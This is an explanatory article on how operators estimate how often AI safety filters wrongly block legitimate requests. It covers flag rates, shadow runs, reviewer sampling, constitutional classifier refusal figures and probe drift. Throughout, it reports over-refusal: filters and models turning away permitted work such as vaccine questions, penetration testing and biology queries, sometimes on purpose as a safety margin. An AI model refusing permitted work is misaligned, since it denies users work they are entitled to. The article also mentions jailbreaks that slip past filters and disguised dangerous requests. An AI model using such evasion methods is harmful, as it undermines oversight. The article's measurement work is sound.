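# Estimating How Often AI Safety Filters Wrongly Block Legitimate Use

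## What a false positive is, and why live traffic does not reveal it

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually add automated checks, called guardrails or safety filters. A filter checks what a user sends to the model, what the model writes back, or what the model is about to do on the user's behalf. It can stop, reroute or question anything that seems to break the company's rules on topics such as malware or biological weapons. Every filter lets through some requests that the rules forbid and blocks some that they permit. Blocking a permitted request is called a false positive, or false block. For example, a student asks how a vaccine works and gets a refusal, or a programmer's debugging session is switched to a weaker model halfway through.

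False positives are easy to count in a laboratory test because someone has already labelled every prompt as harmless or harmful. Live traffic has no such labels, so the company operating the filter knows how many requests it blocked but not which blocks were mistakes. It has to estimate the number of mistakes from indirect evidence, such as reviewers' judgments or users' complaints. To do that, it must first define what counts as a block and what counts as a mistake, which are both harder to define than they seem.

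### Where a filter sits and what it does to a request

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that guard Uber's customer-facing agents. An agent is an AI model that can use tools and take actions as well as write text. Uber's filters are in the two most common positions: an input filter checks each request before the agent receives it, and an output filter checks each response before the user sees it. Users wait while the filters run, so the engineers wanted a verdict in under 100 milliseconds, and the classifier they deployed takes a median of 95. Neither filter inspects the steps in between, such as an agent's call to a payment tool, but some other guards do. In the tests of *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a guard rates the tool calls that an agent proposes, and the run stops before the first blocked call executes.

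A filter may read much more than the user's own words. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything its model Claude Fable 5 reads, including files, memory and web search results. A filter can therefore block an innocent question because of a paragraph in somebody else's document.

The simplest block is a refusal. Anthropic mostly reroutes the message instead. When a check on Fable 5 fires, one of the company's weaker Opus models answers, and the user sees a notice about the switch. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the chat pauses until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. A block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. Filters on agents can also hold an action until a person approves it.

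A block is any intervention by the filter that denies the user the normal result, including rerouting a request to a weaker model. A rerouted user still gets an answer, but it may be worse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap is not a clean measurement. But Opus 4.8 running alone passed 15.8%, so it seems fair to conclude that a diverted user gets roughly the weaker model's work. Users may not notice a block. Fable 5's safeguards against frontier AI development were initially not visible, and in June 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible.

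A filter's false positive rate can depend heavily on whether referring a text to a human reviewer counts as blocking it. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) re-examined the decision records of their own filter, CASCADE. It looks for prompt injection, which is instructions an attacker plants in a text for the model to follow, and it marks each text as allow, review or block. They ran it on 5,000 texts, 1,521 of them harmless. In one configuration, it denied 51 texts and referred 3,424 to a person. If referrals count as blocks, the filter wrongly blocked 178 harmless texts, a false positive rate of 11.70%. If only denials count, it wrongly blocked 23, or 1.51%. On the same run, the share of malicious texts it caught is 94.77% if referrals count and 0.80% if they don't. Neither false positive rate shows that 68.5%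 of all texts went to a reviewer, which would be enough to make most deployments impractical.

Adding a second AI model to help with doubtful cases moved 1,492 texts from review to denial. If texts sent for review count as blocked, the false positive rate stayed at 11.70%. If only denials count, it rose from 1.51% to 4.73%. Even the 1.51% looks odd, because all 23 false denials behind it came from a component that was meant to check the model's answers, but the pipeline ran it on the first 100 characters of the input. The component fired on words like "password", and one of the texts it denied asked how to reset a forgotten password.

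The choice matters just as much for filters on actions. *AgentPolicyForge* rescored one guard's saved ratings under two rules. When only the highest alarm level counted as a block, the guard stopped 3.55% of harmless episodes, and 19.63% of attacks succeeded. When any alarm at level two or above counted, it stopped 14.58% of harmless episodes, and 3.18% of attacks succeeded.

A workable rule is to classify a referral to a reviewer by its effect on the user. If the request waits until a reviewer clears it, the referral is a block, because the user has lost the normal result. If the request goes through and the reviewer looks at it afterwards, the referral is only a flag.

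### Four outcomes and four rates

When a filter's verdict is reduced to block or allow, each request has one of four outcomes. The filter may block a violating request (a true positive) or a legitimate one (a false positive), and it may allow a legitimate request (a true negative) or a violating one (a false negative, or miss).

Consider an invented operator whose 100,000 users send 1,000,000 requests in a month. The filter blocks 1,500 of them. Somebody with perfect knowledge could fill in the rest:

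| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 700 | 998,300 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The operator has only the bottom row and can use it to compute the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the filter blocks or would block, rightly or wrongly. Here the flag rate is 1,500 out of 1,000,000, or 0.15%.

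The false positive rate is the number of false blocks divided by the number of legitimate requests, here 700 out of 999,000, or 0.07%. Pal and colleagues call this the false-blocked rate, FP / (FP + TN). The false share of blocks is the same 700 divided by all 1,500 blocks, or 47%. Statisticians call its complement, the share of blocks that were right, precision. An operator could therefore accurately say that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, and a critic could accurately say that nearly half of the filter's blocks are mistakes.

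The two figures drift so far apart because violations are rare. Write *v* for the share of requests that violate the policy, *d* for the share of violations that the filter catches, and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

false share of blocks = *f* (1 − *v*) / [ *f* (1 − *v*) + *d* *v* ].

In the example, *v* is 0.1%, *d* is 80% and *f* is 0.07%, which gives a false share of 0.0007 / 0.0015, or 47%. If half the attackers give up next month and nothing else changes, including the filter, it will catch about 400 violations and still block about 700 legitimate requests, raising the false share to 64%. The false share is therefore a poor measure of whether a filter has got better or worse from one month to the next, although it is the right measure of how likely a random block is to be a mistake.

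False blocks can also be measured by the share of users affected. If each of the 700 false blocks hit a different person, 0.7% of the 100,000 users had a legitimate request blocked that month, which is ten times the false positive rate and the highest the share could be. False blocks tend to fall on people whose work resembles what the filter forbids, so the real distribution may be closer to 70 security engineers with ten false blocks each. That would be only 0.07% of users, but each would be badly affected. Published figures sometimes count sessions instead. Anthropic wrote at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions. If each session held twenty requests and each affected session had one block, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests.

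### Why nobody holds the right answers

To work out the other two rows of the table from the bottom row, the operator needs to know whether each block was correct, and several things make that difficult.

The most basic reason live traffic does not reveal false positives is that a block prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right. The model wrote no answer, or only half of one, and the user did nothing with it. A bank that wrongly approves a loan eventually finds out because the borrower stops paying, but an operator that blocks a request for network-scanning code never learns whether the code would have been used in a break-in or a school project.

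The user's intent is also hidden. A hospital researcher and someone planning an attack can send the same sentence, and the attacker has every reason to sound like the researcher. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A reviewer who saw only the text of such a request would struggle to say what it was for.

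The policy itself is also vague in borderline cases. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. To apply that rule to a blocked request, a reviewer would have to know what rival models can do, and the correct verdict may change when a competitor releases a new model. Labels that look settled can also be unreliable. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed eight of their filter's apparent false positives, chosen at random. One was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, which the source collection had labelled benign. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the labelling scheme had no category for. Eight requests are too few to estimate a rate, but these two cases are reason to doubt that every request labelled benign is harmless.

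In practice, operators use another verdict, which statisticians call a reference label, in place of the missing one. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude rate the safety of its own conversations. They report that it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a 1% false positive rate. The 78% uses the stronger classifier's verdict as the reference label. If the 1% does too, it measures disagreement between two automated systems, and a conversation that both misjudge will not count as an error.

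Researchers encountered this problem in bail decisions before it arose for AI filters. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person before trial. Lakkaraju and co-authors named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Human decisions determine which outcomes enter the data, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. Kleinberg and co-authors, who studied the bail example at length in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), stressed that judges react to things the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. A jailed defendant and a released one may therefore look alike on paper but differ in how likely they are to return, which would make the released defendant's outcome a bad guide to what the jailed one would have done.

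Lakkaraju and co-authors also proposed a partial solution, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the people released by the most lenient judge, who has released the most people and so has the most known outcomes. It then removes those a predictive model rates as riskiest, until the share still free equals the release rate of a stricter judge. If the judges see comparable defendants, one can then check whether the people the model would have released missed fewer hearings than the people the stricter judge released.

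A guardrail applies one rule to every request and blocks whatever scores above the threshold, so there is no more lenient decision-maker who lets similar requests through. This also rules out the usual correction for an unrepresentative sample, which gives extra weight to the kinds of case that are under-represented among the known outcomes, because that correction needs at least one case of each kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the general point that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. More recently, D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core problem as evaluation data that come from the same decision system one wants to improve.

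Blocked requests differ from bail decisions in one way that helps the operator. Jailing a defendant leaves no record of what he or she would have done if released, but a blocked request usually leaves its full text in a log, where a person can compare it with the policy. The operator can therefore often recover one part of the missing label, whether the request broke the policy, though review takes effort and introduces some error. The other part, what would have happened if the request had gone through, stays unknown unless the operator lets some such requests through.

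### Errors against the policy, errors against the world

Those two parts correspond to two meanings of "mistake". A block is an error against the policy if the operator meant to allow the request, and an error against the world if allowing it would have caused no harm. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers that shows how the two kinds of error differ. It sorts requests into four categories. "Dual use" refers to skills that serve both attackers and defenders.

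| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, moving stolen data out | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, privilege escalation | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
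| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, patching, log analysis, malware reverse engineering | Do not block |

Suppose Fable 5 blocks a request for an exploit from a penetration tester, someone a company pays to break into its own network and report the holes. The block is correct under the policy, which lists high-risk dual use as something to stop, but it is an error in practice because the client signed a contract asking for the break-in. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference between legitimate and harmful cases lies in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier reading text has little access to either. The reverse also happens. An intruder who asks how to patch a server to keep rival intruders out gets help with a benign task, and the policy counts that as a correct decision.

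An operator with a strict policy can therefore have a very low false positive rate against that policy and still turn away a great deal of harmless work. A false positive ordinarily means a block of something that the operator's written policy was meant to allow, because the operator can at least estimate this kind of error by reading requests. The 700 false blocks in the invented month are of this kind.

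The definition is hard to apply to the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that an operator blocks on purpose. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to fire on requests it knows are likely benign, so that a request must look very clearly safe to get through. It gives two reasons: fewer harmful requests get through, and a minor jailbreak (a trick prompt that gets around the filter) is likely to reach only the harmless band next to the dangerous material. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

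There is a decent case that a block inside the margin is not a false positive. The operator weighed the two kinds of error and chose a threshold, and the filter applied it. Counting such a block as an error confuses a consequence of that decision with a malfunction, and may lead engineers to try to fix a filter that works as designed. If the operator widened its margin after a new threat, its reported error rate would jump even though the filter had become no worse at telling requests apart.

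One argument for counting deliberate blocks of harmless requests as false positives is that the user still did not get the result. Another is that an operator could otherwise bring its false positive rate to zero by declaring every block deliberate. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, then narrowed the filter in August 2026. If deliberate blocks cannot be false positives, nearly all of those blocks were correct. Anthropic called the blocks on legitimate biology users false positives, and it uses the term in the same way for its cyber margin.

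The second view seems better for measurement, provided the operator reports the margin separately. Suppose that 400 of the 700 false blocks in the example lie inside a deliberate margin. An operator who leaves them out will report a false positive rate of 0.03% and a false share of 20%, instead of 0.07% and 47%. Readers need both pairs of figures because whether to reduce the 400 depends on where the threshold should be, while reducing the other 300 requires a better classifier. This view still leaves some cases unsettled. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests and also to block a large fraction of them. The published policy does not determine the right outcome for any particular request of this kind, so two careful reviewers could disagree without either being wrong.

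### Why a set of harmless test prompts does not settle the rate

Because live traffic is hard to label, a controlled test looks appealing. One could collect prompts that everyone agrees are harmless, run the filter on them and count the blocks.

One obstacle is that a test can be too small to measure a low false positive rate. *BACGUARD* (2026), which presents a guard for web applications, reports no blocks in 1,732 harmless requests. The 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is still 0.22%, three times the true rate of 0.07% in the invented month. A filter with that true rate would block none of 1,732 harmless requests about three times in ten. To bring the bound down to 0.07%, the testers would need more than 5,000 harmless requests in a row with no block.

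A larger test would still have to resemble real traffic, because the rate of wrongful blocks can depend on the prompts tested. *PGuard* (2026) tests a family of guardrails on real harmless traffic and on XSTest and OR-Bench, two public collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the collections, one variant blocked an average of 6.12% of prompts, and the others averaged between 13.63% and 15.35%. On real traffic, the averages were 3.69% to 5.05% for text and 0.11% to 0.60% for text mixed with images. Prompts that sound dangerous are useful for comparing filters because they concentrate the hard cases, but for the same reason they overstate how often a filter wrongly blocks ordinary users.

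Wording unrelated to the request can also change the false positive rate. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested their filter on 747 pairs in which the same harmless text appeared once alone and once inside a fixed frame that imitated a tool call. The filter flagged 21.15% of the texts alone and 3.21% in the frame. Whoever assembles a test set chooses the proportion of framed texts, and the overall rate depends on that proportion.

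Estimates of the false positive rate depend on how the harmless requests are chosen, even when they all come from the operator's own product. When Pal and colleagues compared candidate models for Uber's filter, the smallest model approved 67% of a random sample of harmless queries but only 49% of the most frequent ones. The model they deployed approved 99% to 100% of each harmless set in that comparison, but wrongly blocked about 3.7% of the harmless messages in the benchmark they built afterwards. That benchmark covers other agents and includes the agents' replies.

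## Counting blocks and running filters without enforcing them

If test prompts cannot establish how often a filter wrongly blocks legitimate requests, the operator has to use live traffic. The easiest thing to measure there is the flag rate, which requires counting requests and blocks but not reading any messages. An operator can also measure it before a filter goes live by running the filter on real requests without blocking any of them.

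### What a flag rate proves

The share of requests a filter wrongly blocks cannot exceed the share it blocks. In the invented month, the filter blocked 0.15% of requests, so it wrongly blocked at most that share. This limit holds regardless of what users intended or how vague the policy is. For a filter with a very low flag rate, the limit may be all the operator needs to know about traffic as a whole, though the filter could still wrongly block a small group of users often.

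As an estimate of the false positive rate, the flag rate is much shakier. In the earlier notation (*v* for the share of violations in traffic, *d* for the share of them caught, *f* for the false positive rate),

flag rate = *f* (1 − *v*) + *d* *v*.

The flag rate is a weighted average of *f* and *d*, so it exceeds the false positive rate for any filter that blocks violations at a higher rate than legitimate requests. In the example, the 0.15% flag rate is made up of 0.07% from false blocks and 0.08% from correct blocks, so an operator who reported it as the false positive rate would overstate that rate by a factor of about two.

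The flag rate is close to the false-block rate only when nearly all blocked requests are legitimate, which happens when the flag rate is far above the share of requests that are violations, *v*. A filter cannot correctly block more violations than there are, so false blocks make up at least the flag rate minus *v*. If *v* is 0.1%, a filter that flags 5% of traffic wrongly blocks at least 4.9% of it, and the flag rate is a good estimate. If the filter flags only 0.15%, false blocks could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15% of traffic. The estimate therefore becomes less reliable as the filter improves, and in practice the operator also has to guess *v*.

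Researchers make the same assumption with public data. *PGuard* treats WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, as benign traffic, and reports that 14 guardrails and variants flag between 1.45% and 14.98% of its queries. On Alpaca, a set of instructions made for training AI models, the same guardrails flag between 0.14% and 3.59%. Part of the difference may come from WildChat users who asked for something forbidden, and *PGuard* counts those flags as mistakes too.

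Changes in the flag rate over time are ambiguous too. If the rate in the example fell from 0.15% to 0.12%, the filter might be making 300 fewer false blocks or missing 300 more violations, or some attackers might have left.

### How a shadow run works

Suppose the operator wants to replace its filter with a new candidate. During a shadow run, the serving system sends each live request to both filters, but only the current filter decides what the user gets. The system logs the candidate's score, the threshold, the rule that fired and the filter version. After some days or weeks, the operator compares the two filters' decisions.

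AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* documents this procedure for AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services product for running agents. AgentCore checks every request against both active and log-only policies but enforces only the active ones. It counts how often each log-only policy matches a request and, separately, how often the policy would have changed the outcome, which AWS calls a decision flip. The second count is more useful because the active policies may already deny some of the matching requests. AgentCore compares each log-only policy with the active set separately, so adding up the flips can count the same request more than once. If two policies each flip the same 100 requests, enabling both will block 100 requests, not 200.

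AWS suggests choosing a threshold by starting with a plausible value, such as 0.7, and collecting scores over a representative period. An operator without labelled data then classifies samples of requests with high, middling and low scores, settles on a threshold and enforces it. AWS also warns that some log-only checks may not finish. It provides a separate count of unfinished checks because they can look like unflagged requests, which would make the flag rate too low.

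Reviewers can compare the candidate with the current filter by reading only the requests that one filter would block and the other wouldn't. Suppose the candidate in the example would block 1,300 requests, of which the current filter also blocks 1,100. The flag rate would fall from 0.15% to 0.13%, but this doesn't show how the number of false blocks would change. Both filters make the same mistakes on the 1,100 shared requests, so the difference depends on the 400 that only the current filter blocks and the 200 that only the candidate would block. If 300 of the 400 and 50 of the 200 are legitimate, the candidate would make 250 fewer false blocks and catch 50 more violations. To learn either filter's total number of false blocks, reviewers would also have to read the 1,100 shared requests.

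Shadow runs are particularly good at exposing a rule's repeated mistakes. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for fabricated content in an agent's output. One of its rules looked for repeated boilerplate, and on the first day it fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. If the monitor had been enforcing its verdicts, the same false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without firing. This is some reassurance about false alarms, but no evidence that the monitor would catch a real fabrication. The developers tested that offline, with only ten cases.

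### What to log, and which products allow it

A count of flags alone provides little more than the upper bound. Most estimates an operator might want later depend on fields the system has to record at the time.

| Field | Later use |
|---|---|
| Request and surrounding conversation | Lets a reviewer judge whether the flag was right |
| Numeric score and threshold | Gives the flag rate at other thresholds and identifies borderline cases |
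| Rule, and whether it fired on input, output or an action | Traces a cluster of false blocks to its cause |
| Versions of the filter and of the guarded model | Separates changes in the system from changes in traffic |
| Enforced or only logged | Keeps real blocks apart from hypothetical ones |
| Whether the model itself refused | Shows what the filter added |
| Pseudonymous user and conversation identifiers | Gives the number of people affected and links blocks to retries and appeals |
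| Whether the check finished | Separates unflagged requests from unchecked ones |

The large cloud companies all sell guardrails with some form of log-only mode. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the guardrail takes no action but returns what it found. An operator can see, for instance, that a filter set to high strength would have blocked a text because of a low-confidence detection. Google's Model Armor has an equivalent for requests to Gemini models, which Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* calls "Inspect only". Microsoft's *content filter annotations* describes an annotate mode for optional filters, which reports flagged content without filtering it. Operators can choose between blocking and annotating when they set up a guardrail, according to Microsoft's *how to create guardrails*.

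These modes differ in how much detail they return. Microsoft rates content such as violence or hate as safe, low, medium or high, so an operator can compare only three cut-off points. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a detect-only service that returns numeric severity and confidence scores, which allow any threshold. The customer's own software then handles any blocking, retrying or logging.

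### Replaying stored traffic

Replay runs a candidate filter over requests the operator has already stored. It takes hours instead of weeks. The operator can also run every new version on the same requests, so differences in flag rate between versions cannot come from differences in traffic.

The stored requests may be a poor sample, though. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million stored ChatGPT conversations, from August 2025 to March 2026, to forecast how often new models would misbehave. The sample included only users who allowed their data to be used for improving models, and it left out temporary chats, employee traffic, business accounts, the API and the coding product Codex. The paper therefore describes its estimates as most representative of the remaining traffic. The same exclusions could distort an estimate of false blocks even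 more, because security engineers and biologists may well do much of their work through business accounts or the API.

Stored conversations also contain the old system's answers, so replaying them through an output filter tests it only on what the old model wrote. If the old filter cut a conversation short, there are no later turns to test. A shadow run has a similar gap, because a candidate output filter can't be tested on requests that the current filter stops before the model answers.

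### The Constitutional Classifiers figures

Anthropic has published flag rates for several generations of filters called constitutional classifiers. These are AI models trained on synthetic examples, which another model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers prioritized robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This flag rate is a good estimate of the false positive rate, since very few of Claude's users can have been asking about such weapons. An improved version for the same weapons refused about 1.74%, after the team expanded the list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and made the training data more varied.

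The best-known figure, 0.38%, comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users and found 0.38 percentage points more refusals than with an unguarded model, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the paper, describes the increase as not statistically significant, but that depends on the test. If the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations, for example, treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the increase from just below zero to 0.8 points. But both systems appear to have been tested on the same conversations. If the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, the increase is real, though its size could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

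*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later shadow run of a successor on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A first stage that uses little compute read the model's internal activations to screen every exchange, and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The final flag rate was 0.05%, so counting escalations as blocks would overstate it by a factor of about 110. *PGuard* reports a smaller gap for its own two-stage system, whose first stage flagged 0.215% of Alpaca responses and whose second stage upheld 0.056%.

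Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38%, a reduction of 87%. But their own table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic for the previous generation, which would make the reduction only 32%. Two intermediate designs in the same table had lower rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

| System | What the figure measures | Figure |
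|---|---|---|
| Prototype, four weapon types | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% |
| Improved version, four weapon types | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | about 1.74% |
| Chemical weapons only | Rise over an unguarded model, in 5,000 conversations | 0.38 points |
| "Last generation" in the 2026 paper, four weapon types | Share of production queries refused | 0.073% |
| 2026 production system | Share of production queries flagged in shadow | 0.05% |

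The 0.38% and 0.073% figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, so it excludes requests that the model would have refused anyway. It also comes from classifiers with different rules and looser thresholds. Sharma and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn WildChat queries, while Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the older design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The guarded models also differ, and people may use a newer model for different work.

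The difference in units alone could explain most of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%, as with blocks counted by session. If conversations averaged five queries (an invented figure) and each refused conversation contained one refusal, 0.38% of conversations would be 0.076% of queries. The 0.073% seems the better baseline for the new system because both rates are shares of queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the 2026 paper, presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused, whether harmless or not, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries. The true figure is lower if some flagged queries really concerned weapons, and at such a low flag rate even rare violations make a difference. If one query in 4,000 was a violation that the system caught, half of the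 flags were correct.

### What users and the model would have done

A flag rate also doesn't show how many of the flagged requests the model would have refused without the filter. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated a guardrail's refusals from the model's own. The guardrail replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so they could count its blocks by exact match and then count the model's refusals among the remaining answers. They sent 100 harmful prompts in each condition. When the guardrail read the prompts as sent, it blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of all refusals. When it read the plain request behind each disguised prompt, which no deployed filter would see, its share rose to 99%. When the prompts arrived as images, which the text-only guardrail could not read, its share was zero.

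Those percentages come from harmful prompts and two open-weight models, so they provide little evidence of how false blocks divide between filter and model in a commercial service. The counting method applies better there. But even an exact count of filter blocks and model refusals does not show what the filter changed, because the model might also have refused some of the prompts that the filter stopped first. Measuring the filter's effect requires a comparison with no filter. Zhang, Guan and colleagues ran one separately, and a shadow run provides one if no other filter is active. If the model in the invented month would itself have refused 200 of the 700 legitimate requests that the filter blocked, the filter still made 700 false blocks, but removing them all would give a normal answer to only 500 requests.

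The image test also shows why an operator should distrust a flag rate of zero. Two text-only guardrails blocked none of 300 image prompts, a third of which were harmful, because the images never reached them.

Users' reactions are harder to measure in a shadow run because nobody is blocked, so nobody appeals, clicks through a warning, cancels a subscription or rephrases a blocked question. A programmer who would try three wordings before giving up may add three blocks to a live count but only one flag to a shadow count. The live flag rate can therefore exceed the shadow rate even if the filter and the users' needs are the same.

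A shadow run can also overcount blocks. After a real block, the user may leave or continue with a weaker model, but in a shadow run the conversation continues and may trigger more flags in exchanges that enforcement would have prevented. A chemistry student's long session could produce twenty flags in a shadow run but only one block under enforcement. Counting only the first flag in each conversation avoids most of this overcounting, but it ignores users who would have returned to the subject after a block. Shadow and enforced runs can diverge faster with agents, since an agent whose action fails may try another within seconds.

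### When the model changes and the traffic does not

A filter's flag rate can jump overnight even when what users send hasn't changed. Some filters are probes, simple classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations, and updating the model changes those activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on older versions of public models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same probes and thresholds on the updated models with the same prompts.

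The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons across 16 updates and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. The one large fall came with a drop in the share of harmful prompts caught, from 73.8% to 36.5%, so the filter had not improved.

AUROC, a common measure of classifier quality, moved by at most 0.0058 in the 18 comparisons, even though the false positive rate changed. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones as often as before, but more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the scores accounted for most of the change in the false positive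 rate.

Eight of the ten doublings were in the first group of nine comparisons, most of which replaced a raw base model with an instruction-trained one. That is probably a bigger step than a typical product update. In the second group, mostly updates between instruction-trained models, two of nine doubled and six stayed within a factor of two. The groups also differed in their data and input format, so the kind of update may not explain the contrast. Anthropic's 2026 system has a probe as its first stage, so the 0.05% from Sonnet 4.5 may not hold for a later model. Filters that read only text avoid this problem, although a new model may phrase its answers differently, which could change how often they set off an output filter.

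If an update doubled the false positive rate in the running example, the filter would make about 700 more false blocks a month and the flag rate would rise from 0.15% to 0.22%. On a dashboard, this would look the same as 700 additional attacks. The operator can tell the two apart by running a fixed set of harmless prompts through the system after every update. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in their flag rate cannot come from a change in what users send.

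The same prompts can be used to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored harmless prompts, which brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. The stored set has to be free of harmful prompts. When they mixed in ten harmful prompts with high scores, the new threshold was so high that the filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The set also has to be larger when the target rate is low. At 0.07%, the operator in the example would need perhaps 100,000 harmless prompts, which should produce about 70 flags.

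## Reviewing a sample of blocked and allowed requests

Somebody has to read the requests to find out which blocks were mistakes. A small team could read all 1,500 blocks in the invented month. An operator with a thousand times the traffic can't do that, so its reviewers read a random sample and use it to estimate how many of all the blocks were mistakes.

### Drawing and judging the sample

The operator first defines the population, such as every request that one version of the filter blocked in May. It also chooses a unit, here the request, because the false positive rate is a share of requests.

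The sample has to be random, with a known chance of selection for every block. Blocks that users complained about are easy to collect, but they are probably wrong more often than average. The top of a list sorted by likelihood of error has the same drawback. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a way to rank a monitor's alarms for human review. Ranking is a good way to find mistakes to fix, but if 90 of the top 100 blocks in a list of 1,500 turn out to be wrong, the operator still knows very little about the other 1,400.

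Reviewers shouldn't know what the filter decided, because they may look for a reason to justify a block or, if they are frustrated with the filter, to excuse the request. A batch made up only of blocked requests would reveal the decision, so the operator has to mix in allowed ones. Refusal messages and half-finished answers also reveal it, so they have to be hidden. For an input filter, reviewers can read just the text up to the point where the filter acted. For an output filter, the system must have saved the answer it withheld so that reviewers can read it.

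Reviewers then judge each request against the written policy that applied on the day of the request, and name the rule it breaks, if any. Asking whether they would have blocked it themselves invites personal opinions. Reviewers, including AI reviewers, also need a "can't tell" option. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even without evidence. In an invented example, Claude decides that a user dislikes running because the user asked for book recommendations.

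### From the sample to the month

Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 1,500 blocks and judge 150 of them legitimate. With *N* blocks in the population, *n* in the sample and *x* judged legitimate, the estimates are

false share of blocks: *p* = *x* / *n* = 150 / 300 = 50%

false blocks: *N* × *p* = 1,500 × 50% = 750.

The usual 95% confidence interval for the share is

*p* ± 1.96 × √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ),

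or 50% plus or minus about 6 points. That puts the number of false blocks between about 665 and 835. The true number, which only the reader knows, is 700. Because the reviewers read a fifth of all the blocks, the operator can multiply the margin by √(1 − *n*/*N*), which shrinks it to about 5 points, or 76 blocks either way.

The margin of error depends mostly on how many blocked requests reviewers read, and hardly at all on how many the filter blocked. If the filter had blocked 1.5 million requests, 300 reviews would still give a margin of about 6 percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 1,200 reviews.

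Violations are rare enough that the operator can divide by all 1,000,000 requests instead of only the legitimate ones. This gives a false positive rate of 0.075%, with a range of roughly 0.07% to 0.08%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes or requests they couldn't decide. If they marked "can't tell" on 30 of the 150 blocked requests that they didn't judge legitimate, the share of false blocks in the sample could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

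### Languages, user groups and rare rules

An accurate overall figure can hide a group of users whose legitimate requests are blocked unusually often. Suppose 60 of the 1,500 blocked requests were in Vietnamese. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. If 9 of those 12 were legitimate, the 95% interval for the share of Vietnamese blocks that were wrong would run from 43% to 95%. The operator would have reason to worry, but the interval would be too wide to conclude much more.

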